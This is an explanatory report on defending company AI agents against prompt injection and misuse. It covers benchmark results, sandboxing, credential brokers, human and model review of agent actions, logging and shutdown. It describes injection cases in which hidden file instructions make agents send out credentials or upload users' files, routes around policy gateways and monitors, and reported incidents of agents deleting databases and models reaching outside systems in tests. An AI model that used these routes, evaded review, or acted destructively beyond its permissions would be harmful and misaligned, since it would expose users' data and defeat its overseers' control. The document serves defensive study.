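Most of the results come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Each case puts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly put it and where the agent will read it.

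The benchmark measures how often the agent completes its task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code checks the result, such as whether money left the simulated account. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because a prompt injection might fool it too.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, when there was no attack, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent, down from 79.4% without it, a difference of about three of the 97 tasks. Under attack, the completion rate rose from 54.0% to 61.3% because attacks disrupted fewer tasks.

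CaMeL's results depend heavily on whether its policy checks are on. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with newer models. With the policy checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with the checks off. Many tasks became impossible because they required the agent to act on untrusted text.

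Separating the models stops many attacks before any policy applies. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. Some of the remaining attacks got through CaMeL when its checks were turned off.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that fewer tasks will fail under CaMeL as models get better at planning and writing code. This may be true for tasks that fail because of a poor plan, but a better planner can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

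Several 2026 systems try to keep the protection while completing more tasks. Garby and colleagues built RANDORI, an agent that tracks sources much as CaMeL does. It can also mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable, for instance when the user has asked it to make a payment specified in a certain file. It makes this exception before reading the file, and the exception is visible in its plan. RANDORI completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

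*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT, in which the agent writes its actions as a program in the language Scala. Before any action takes effect, a compiler checks the program and rejects it if it would send protected data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| System | AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
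|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | All four settings | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | 76.3%, down from 79.4% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | Banking | None in completed runs | 18 of 48 runs |
| RANDORI | Banking | 2 of 1,296 runs | About twice CaMeL's rate |
| TACIT | All four settings | One | Comparable to CaMeL in its own tests |
| SecureClaw | All four settings | 4 of 629, down from 198 | 59 of 97, down from 68 |

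The researchers used different models and settings, so small differences between the rows mean little. RANDORI is the strongest candidate to succeed CaMeL because its developers compared the two on the same tasks and proved security properties of the software that runs it, but they tested it only on banking. TACIT's attack result covers all four settings, and SecureClaw gives the clearest count of additional failed tasks, nine out of 97.

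AgentDojo has also become easier to pass. In *AutoDojo*, a 2026 benchmark that generates new attacks, AgentDojo's original fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A detector reduced that to zero, but the attacks generated in *AutoDojo* still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A low success rate for the old attack may therefore reflect the model more than the policy around it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the attacker had already taken over the model completely.

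### Actions that never reach the gateway

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. AWS says its enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the AgentCore gateway. A Cedar policy therefore wouldn't cover calls an agent made directly, using a stray token or a broad cloud role like the one in AgentCore's starter toolkit.

Some agents also have built-in tools that don't use the gateway. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent can't protect these tools when it runs as a proxy, which is the version that doesn't require changing the agent's code. Ma and Schmid say the main risk of deploying their system is false assurance, because its guarantees no longer hold if a company leaves one important interface unprotected.

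The company can block these routes in the receiving system. If the ERP system releases payments only for requests that carry the gateway's credential, a direct call with another token fails. This works only if the agent can't read the gateway's credential.

Shell access is harder to control. If a policy forbids the tool delete_database but allows run_command, the agent can write a script that sends the same deletion request to the control plane. Checking the text of each command is weak protection, because a program can do the same thing in many ways and may start other programs, as the "find" command could in Amazon Q Developer.

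TACIT has this limit too. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once an agent starts an outside program, the compiler's guarantee no longer covers what that program does, and only the list of permitted commands still applies. They recommend a short list of specific safe commands and a sandbox. One of their examples of the risk is sbt, a tool for building software. It runs code from the project's own build files, so an agent that can edit those files can make it do almost anything. A company should leave such tools off the list unless they run in a sandbox.

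### When a model writes the policy

Someone has to write these rules, and an agent that handles many kinds of task would need a different set for each. AWS lets administrators describe a rule in ordinary language and converts it to Cedar. They can read the result before using it, but they have to know Cedar well enough to notice a mistake like the one with the $500 refund.

Progent has a model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. In the Slack example, the policy at first allows only a search for the to-do email. The to-do list then shows that the agent will need to read other emails and post a message, so the model proposes adding these permissions.

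An attacker could try to influence such a revision. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, to check whether the new policy would allow more than the old one. If so, the revision needs approval; if the new policy allows less, it takes effect at once. Only 6% of the revisions in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, few enough that a person could probably review them.

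The solver can detect when a policy has become broader, but not whether the first version was already too broad. If the user's request is vague, the model may allow too much from the start. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every revision, and attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every broader revision, no attacks succeeded. Reviewing the first policy is therefore worthwhile, at least for agents that can move money.

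### Permitted actions that are wrong

A policy can work exactly as written and still allow the wrong payment. In all four attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw, the agent took only permitted actions, but in three it dealt with the wrong person or account, and in the fourth it changed the wrong workspace item. More specific rules could have caught these cases, though they might also have blocked some genuine tasks.

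Other cases are harder to fix with rules. In both of RANDORI's failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Tracking the source of the data couldn't help because the user had told the agent to trust that file. Without the option to accept untrusted values, RANDORI blocked the attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

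Attacks succeed more often when users leave more of the decision to the agent, for example by asking it to "deal with today's post" instead of "pay invoice 318 from Harlow Paper". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an unprotected Gemini-2.5-Flash, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action open and in 13.9% when the request was fully specified.

The accounts department could also require every payment to match an order placed before the invoice arrived. The false request in RANDORI's tests would have failed this check. Electricity bills would fail it too, because nobody orders each month's electricity, so the company would need a separate rule for such bills.

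## How can isolation and reversible actions limit the damage?

Token limits and action checks will sometimes let a harmful action through, as happened with the false payment requests in RANDORI's tests. The damage then depends on what else the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo what it did. A company can prepare for both without knowing how the agent will go wrong.

Containment means restricting what an agent's environment lets it reach, regardless of what the model does. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that check whether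 Claude is departing from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections work in such a case.

### Files, processes and network connections

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, networks and processes a program can reach. For the coding agent that fixes a date error in booking software, the limits might be:

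- **Files:** it can change the project's folder, but can't open other projects or saved cloud keys.
- **Processes:** its commands can't gain administrator rights or interfere with other programs, and any program they start has the same limits.
- **Network:** it can connect only to approved addresses, such as the model's provider and a package registry.

A harmless-looking command may start another program, which a check of the command's text can miss. The process limits help because they keep that program inside the sandbox too.

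File and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read. Without file limits, it could tamper with the system around it, escape the sandbox and regain network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out. Neither limit can be total, because the agent has to read the project's private code and usually needs some network connection.

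It also matters whether a file limit covers reading or only writing. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but change only those in the project folder. A stray token like the one at PocketOS would therefore stay readable unless the user blocked its location. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex keeps certain folders read-only even inside a project that the agent may edit. They include the folder with Codex's own settings, which a hijacked agent might otherwise change to loosen its limits.

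On company servers, it is safest to block every connection and then open only the few that the agent needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes this for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. In this design, the agent has no network route to the interface that controls the servers. It can request changes only through a gateway, so it can't skip a policy check there by calling the interface directly. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

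### What does the sandbox share with the host?

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. If an agent's code shares a kernel with the host (the machine it runs on), a flaw in that kernel may let the code escape the sandbox.

| Type of sandbox | Kernel | What else it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS | The host's | The host's files and programs, except those the rules block |
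| Container | The host's | Only the folders that someone connects to it |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute that handles most requests itself | Only the folders that someone connects to it |
| Small virtual machine (microVM) | Its own | The physical hardware and any connected folders |

An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a small virtual machine still has to break the software that runs the machine in order to escape. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker for this reason. He leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on the kind of attack.

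Judging a sandbox product requires knowing its settings as well as its type. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products with their default settings on a Linux server and counted how many of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks were reachable in each. The count was 5 for gVisor, 11 for a container product, and 7, 11 and 12 for three products built on small virtual machines. These counts show how much the settings matter, but they don't rank the products by safety, because an attacker can't necessarily exploit a feature just by reaching it.

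The products differed even more in how quickly they adopted security fixes for their underlying software. Some did so immediately, while another was more than 471 days behind. That delay is serious when code inside the sandbox may try to escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that capable models can find and exploit weaknesses that researchers plant in containers.

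### Using a credential without seeing it

An agent in a sandbox often still needs to use a service that requires a login. A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real credential and adds it to permitted requests. Anthropic uses one in the web version of Claude Code, where the agent works on a rented cloud machine:

1. The agent asks to upload its changes to GitHub, using a limited credential that only the broker accepts.
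2. The broker checks this credential and the request, for example whether the changes go to the branch that the user chose.
3. If both are in order, the broker attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The agent never has the GitHub token, so it can't send the token to an attacker or leave a copy in a vendor's records, as happened with other credentials at Cursor.

A hijacked agent can still make any request the broker permits, so the check in step 2 is as important as hiding the token. A broker that attached an administrator's token to every request would keep the token secret but let the agent use all the administrator's permissions.

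### Fewer permission prompts, and some flaws

When Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025, it reported that the feature had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without the developer's approval. Anthropic doesn't give the number of developers or tasks behind the figure, which measures the drop in prompts and not how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

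Anthropic claimed at the time that sandboxing would leave even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", but its later account gives reasons to doubt this. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside the company reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before it processes a project's settings.

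Another flaw affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network limit allowed connections to Anthropic because the product needs them, and it didn't check whose account received the files. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

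The same problem can arise with any approved address. If a company lets its agent connect to a file-sharing site, the agent may be able to upload files to any account there, including an attacker's. A proxy that checks the account as well as the address can prevent this. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products held up, while the failures were in parts it had built itself.

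Between July and September 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests in which isolation had failed or was misconfigured (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026; Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Companies with less experience of containing AI systems have even more reason to test their own isolation. They can place a dummy secret outside the sandbox and set up a harmless server at a forbidden address, then check that code in the sandbox can't reach either. They should repeat the test after changing the sandbox's settings or upgrading the model.

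### Separate environments and staged changes

Calling a database "test" doesn't protect the production database if the same credential gives access to both. A separate cloud account for testing, with its own credentials and no network route to production, would have confined the Replit agent's mistake to the test system.

An ERP test system should have no connection to the bank. A test copy of the payroll contains real salaries unless someone has replaced them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and giving isolated agents no write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the evidence.

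When an agent does need to change production, it can prepare the change and leave it to be applied in a separate step. For example, a coding agent can open a pull request, and an invoice agent can save a draft or add the invoice to a list of proposed payments. In the cloud, an agent can propose a plan that lists every resource it would change, and the company can apply the plan to a few servers first and stop if errors increase.

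The receiving system should enforce this arrangement. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a Kubernetes rule that rejects any request from an agent's account to delete running software, with a message to open a pull request instead. The rule applies even if the agent bypasses the gateway, but it wouldn't stop an agent using a token from a person's account, because it covers only agents' accounts.

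### Delayed deletion and backups

With delayed deletion, a system hides the data and erases it only after a waiting period, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows. This protects the data only if the agent's credential doesn't let it shorten the waiting period or erase the data early. The delay doesn't help if the agent overwrites every customer's address with the wrong one, because the agent hasn't deleted anything.

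Backups cover that case, as long as the agent can't delete or overwrite them. A company can keep them in a separate cloud account that the agent can't reach with any credential or role available to it. Some storage services can also lock a copy for a fixed period, during which even an administrator can't delete it.

How much data the company can recover depends on how often it makes backups and how long it keeps them. If it makes a copy every six hours, it may lose up to six hours of work. If it keeps each copy for 30 days and notices an error after 40, every remaining copy contains the error. The company also needs to practise restoring the data, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

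### Reversal postings in an ERP system

ERP systems generally correct a posted accounting document with a second document, called a reversal posting, instead of deleting the original. Suppose an agent posts an invoice for 4,200 to the wrong supplier. The reversal posts the same amounts with debit and credit exchanged:

| Document | Office supplies | Supplier's account |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Debit 4,200 | Credit 4,200 |
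| Reversal | Credit 4,200 | Debit 4,200 |
| Net effect | 0 | 0 |

Both documents stay in the books, so an auditor can see the mistake and its correction. But the reversal changes only the accounts, so if the company has already paid the 4,200, it still has to get the money back. If it has already closed its books for the month, the correction may fall in the next month, after managers have relied on the wrong figures.

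### Which actions can be undone?

Researchers sort agents' actions by whether a later action can repair them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) takes its categories from work on databases in the 1980s. If W is the state of the outside world and a is the agent's action, the action is reversible if there is an undo action u such that:

u(a(W)) = W

An action is compensable if it cannot be undone exactly but a further action can produce an acceptable result. An action is irreversible if no such further action exists or if its cost would be prohibitive.

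| Setting | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP system | Saving a draft invoice | Posting an invoice, which a reversal can cancel | Paying an attacker who has withdrawn the money |
| Cloud | Adding an unused label to a server | Shutting down a server by mistake, causing a short outage | Deleting a database and all its backups |
| Developer environment | Editing a file on a private branch | Releasing a faulty version, then a corrected one | Publishing customers' personal data |

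A sent payment is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. A supplier may return money paid by mistake, but a thief won't, and the bank may be unable to recover it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements as irreversible, which is the safer assumption when designing an agent's limits. A data leak is more clearly irreversible. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make people forget a customer's medical history, and restoring a backup doesn't delete the copies they have made.

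*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring the state before an agent's change: a full record of that state exists, the agent's account can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, judged that 203 of them have an effect, and labelled 115 of those irreversible. These labels are rough. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same.

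Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later change in all four. When the agent and the other person had changed the same line, this method made no change and left the decision to a person. A company should check what has changed since the mistake before it restores anything.

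*Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state offered any way to roll back changes. Until better tools exist, a company can at least identify in advance which actions have effects that no later action can offset. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit authorisation for these.

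### What tighter isolation costs

Isolation takes away some of the access that makes an agent useful. A coding agent with no network connection can't install a package it needs or look up current documentation. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) warns that a fixed sandbox policy often either is too restrictive for the task or grants capabilities the agent doesn't need.

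Inconvenience may also discourage people from using sandboxes. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38%) currently ran them in a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight reported trouble with networking, eight with repeating their setup, and seven with sharing files. Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts and was developing a sandbox himself, so the results may not apply more widely. Most of those who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered it, which suggests that turning sandboxes on by default would help more than removing every inconvenience.

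Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork kept out the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

A company can reduce these drawbacks by using different sandboxes for different tasks. An agent that researches suppliers can have internet access but no access to internal records. Another agent can analyse payroll records in a sandbox with no internet access. If the payroll agent needs a current exchange rate, a small program outside its sandbox can fetch the rate and pass in only that number.

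## What can people add by approving and monitoring an agent's actions?

A company can have a person approve an agent's riskier actions before they take effect, and monitor the others so that someone can step in. A person may notice things that no rule covers, such as a payment demand in English from a supplier who has always written in German. But reviewers have limited time and easily get used to clicking "approve".

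### What a reviewer has to see

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay invoice 318 from Harlow Paper, and the gateway holds the payment until the finance manager approves it. To judge it, the manager needs four pieces of information:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Release 4,200 to the account ending in 7731 |
| Its target | Invoice 318 in the live ERP system |
| Its effect | The money leaves today, for an account the company has never paid before |
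| The source of the request | The manager asked for the payment, but the account number came from an email |

If the screen said only "Pay Harlow Paper's invoice", the manager would probably approve the payment. That summary would be accurate, but it would leave out the account number.

The agent's own summary of a payment is weak evidence because the same model proposed the payment. An attacker who got the model to use a different account could also have got it to describe the payment as routine. Even without an attacker, the summary may describe the intended payment instead of the one the tool call will make. The gateway should therefore take the details it shows the approver from the call itself and from the ERP system's records.

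Anthropic applied the same idea to auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the tools' results, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorised.

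Even the exact command may not be enough without its effect, as when Alexey Grigorev approved the command that deleted his course database.

An approval should also cover only the action the user was shown. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, when a user overrules a refusal, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and similar actions later need their own approval.

### How many approvals can people handle?

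Suppose a company has 200 agents that each take 50 actions a day, and it refers 5% of the actions to a person. The number of reviews each day is:

200 × 50 × 0.05 = 500

Reviewing 500 actions at two minutes each takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The company would need more than two people doing nothing else all day. If it has one person with two hours to spare, it can refer at most 60 of the 10,000 actions, or 0.6%, for review.

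It could get there by shortening each review to 14 seconds, but nobody can check a bank account against a supplier's record in that time. The better way is to refer fewer actions and choose them by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The company might divide the 500 like this:

| Type of action | Number a day | What a person does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as saving a draft invoice | 380 | Nothing, but the system logs it | 0 |
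| Correctable afterwards, such as posting an invoice | 100 | Checks one in ten afterwards, for two minutes each | 20 minutes |
| Impossible or very costly to undo, such as paying a new account | 20 | Approves each one first, taking ten minutes | 200 minutes |

The total is now 3 hours and 40 minutes, and the most dangerous actions get five times as much attention as before.

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which actions need a person's approval. A payment of 12 may be impossible to get back, but reviewing it isn't worth ten minutes of anyone's time if a daily limit stops such payments from adding up. Restarting the main database at noon is easy to recover from, but a person should approve it because it could stop every shop from selling for several minutes.

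The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting a system and deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself can classify its own action as harmless.

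Reviewers won't always agree on what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labeled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A company therefore needs written examples of what to refuse, or the outcome will depend on who is on duty. The paper also treats human attention as limited, and an attacker can exploit that limit by getting the agent to send reviewers many harmless requests, so that they hardly look at the harmful one.

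### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most prompts are for safe commands, so even a careful user would accept nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more revealing. People do seem to read when the decision is larger and comes up less often.

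In another Anthropic test, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

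In the study, hurried approval also added little to an automatic check. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined.

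Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, but they did not measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the year, and any improvement in their code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments. The proposed remedies are still worth trying because they take little effort. A team can rotate its reviewers and have a second person check the work when someone has approved a long run of changes. It could also measure attention directly by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a reviewer should refuse.

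### Can a model do the reviewing?

Auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while scripted runs still started in manual mode. As Anthropic first described it, the review worked as follows:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a review.
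2. A model makes a quick yes-or-no check of everything else and blocks whatever looks doubtful.
3. If the quick check objects, the model reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
4. After a refusal, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is there, as in a scripted run, the session ends.

The second look reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

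| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones that users hadn't authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At these rates, false alarms at the company with 10,000 actions a day would fall from 850 to 40 a day. The 17% figure is much less certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

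In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Another person reviewing the action can make the same mistake, but the user who gave the instruction knows what they meant.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Many of the requests were unclear about what the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, partly because the agent often made its changes by editing project files, which the reviewing model did not check. It still missed 70% of the unauthorised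 actions it did check.

The 81% and 17% figures are not directly comparable, because Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, whereas Anthropic's came from its employees' ordinary work. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it for two weeks, and after Anthropic made changes, the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Still, a company whose staff give agents vague instructions should expect a miss rate above 17%.

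In August, Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts had succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, in a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. But the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode too. On average, only 0.09% succeeded, which is less than one in 720, so the result is weak support for automatic review. The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's version, Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

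Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automatic review is better than constant prompts but wants independent confirmation of the results. He doubts that automatic review could catch a project whose instructions tell the agent to prepare for a test by running a package that secretly steals data, because the command would look like an ordinary part of the job.

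*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of a separate agent to decide whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. People accept Claude Code's permission prompts at close to the same rate, so an approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careful.

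Automatic review also has to cover work that one agent delegates to another. A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user, so a reviewer that looks only at the sub-agent would consider everything authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when an agent delegates it, and checks the sub-agent's actions again before the results return to the orchestrator.

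For routine coding, the evidence favours automatic review over repeatedly asking people for approval. It is much less informative about a finance manager who reviews 20 payments a day with the supplier records open, because nobody in these tests worked that way. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A company can have a model review the thousands of ordinary actions, which gives people more time to review the few that could do lasting damage.

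### What a useful log contains

Nobody can approve every action, so a company also needs a record that lets it find out afterwards what an agent did and why. The invoice agent's payment might appear in the ERP system, the gateway and the bank's records, each with a different reference. An investigator needs to be able to connect them:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task number, the same in every system | T-88214 |
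| User | The finance manager |
| Agent, its model version and the agent that started it | Invoice agent, version 12, started by the orchestrator |
| Instruction | "Pay invoice 318 from Harlow Paper" |
| Material the agent read | Invoice 318, supplier record, one email |
| Tool call | Release 4,200 to the account ending in 7731 |
| Credential used | The token's reference number, never the token itself |
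| Decisions | Allowed by the payment policy, approved by the finance manager at 10:02 |
| Result | Paid, ERP document 5100318 |

The identities of the user and the agent should come from the token, which can contain both. Each call, including those made by sub-agents, has to carry the task number, and the receiving system has to store it. The row for what the agent read lets an investigator trace the payment to the email that caused it.

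OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains how the company uses such records. The company's security software may report that Codex did something unusual on an employee's computer, but not why. A second agent looks up the original request, the tool calls, the approvals, the results and any blocked network connections. This agent sends its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

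The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that logs can grow very large and that much of their content may be repetitive. Logs can also leak secrets. The attacker who got into Cursor found working credentials in stored records of what agents had read, so logging software should remove secrets before it saves anything.

The agent must not be able to write to the log, because it could erase evidence or add a false entry recording that the manager had approved a bad payment. The gateway and the ERP system should write the entries and send them to storage that the agent's credentials can't open. If the company also keeps the agent's own account of its work, it should store that account separately and compare it with the log, since a difference may be the first sign of trouble. The agencies add that a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

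### What anomaly detection can miss

Anomaly detection means learning what normal activity looks like and raising an alert when something differs from it. This works well for a script. Suppose a nightly script makes 40 calls to the ERP system on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 2. On a night with 60 calls, the difference is:

(60 − 40) / 2 = 10 standard deviations

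An agent might average 40 calls a night with a standard deviation of 30, because some invoices are simple and others take a lot of searching. A night with 60 calls is then only 0.67 standard deviations above average, which would happen on many ordinary nights. An attacker could have the agent make 20 extra calls every night without standing out.

The company could make the detector more sensitive, but that would cause more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 daily actions, it produces 100 false alerts a day. If only one action that day is harmful, the security team has to find it among about a hundred harmless ones, and it will get used to dismissing alerts just as developers get used to approving prompts.

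Normal behaviour also changes whenever the company upgrades the model or gives the agent a new task. If an attacker was already in control while the detector was learning, the detector treats the attacker's activity as normal. A single payment to the wrong account may differ from a genuine one only in the account number.

Fixed rules can catch some misuse even when an agent's normal behaviour varies. The invoice agent never has a reason to open a password store or create a user, so a single attempt is enough to trigger an alert. The company can also plant a decoy credential that no legitimate task would use, so that any use of it triggers an alert.

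The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an alert to a person would have come too late. The agencies recommend monitoring that can pause an agent and automatically restrict its permissions when it does something unexpected. A false alarm would then delay some invoices, but most companies would prefer that to losing a database.

In a survey of 235 security leaders reported by Çıtak (2026), 95% doubted they could detect or contain the misuse of an agent. The question measured their confidence rather than their performance, and one of the survey's two publishers, Saviynt, sells identity software.

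### Who owns which agent?

To investigate or stop an agent, a company has to know that it exists and who is responsible for it. SAP calls it "agent sprawl" when teams create and connect agents faster than the company can list them, assign owners and retire the ones it no longer needs.

SAP's LeanIX unit, which sells software for keeping such lists, surveyed 228 architects and IT decision-makers at its customers in March 2026. Only 49% had even partial visibility into the agents in use or the AI features in their existing applications. In 48% of companies, several departments shared the management of agents without clearly defined responsibility, while 37% had made a specific department or team responsible. More than 80% of respondents couldn't see how their agents performed or whether they complied with the rules.

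This is a vendor's survey of its own customers, and its results support buying the vendor's product. The respondents also may not know everything their security colleagues know. But companies that already pay for software to track their applications are probably better organised than most, so the gap could well be larger elsewhere.

An entry in the inventory should include:

- a named owner, and someone who can act when the owner is away
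- the agent's purpose, its model and where it runs
- its accounts, credentials and tools
- the agents it may start or give work to
- how to stop it, and the date when someone must renew or retire it

A register of agents kept by hand soon goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running and denying access to any agent that isn't in it. Denying access gives teams a reason to register their agents, because unregistered ones stop working. This doesn't block an agent that uses an employee's login, so the company also has to look for accounts that make calls at night or faster than a person could.

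### How to stop an agent

In a July notice about the models that broke into Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to have ways of halting agents and, where necessary, reversing their actions. Telling the agent to stop isn't one of them, because that is only more text for the model to read. The controls outside the model have to do it, in this order:

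1. **Revoke the tokens.** The security team cancels the agent's tokens and keys, blocks new ones and has the receiving systems refuse those already in use. If the team ended the session first, a scheduler could restart the agent, or a thief could go on using a copied token.
2. **End running sessions and sub-agents.** This includes queued requests and any jobs the agent has started in the cloud. The task number in the logs helps to find them.
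3. **Preserve the logs.** The team copies the logs, the agent's memory and its disk to storage that routine clean-up can't reach. It should stop the agent's machine without deleting it, since the machine may hold the only copy of what the agent read.
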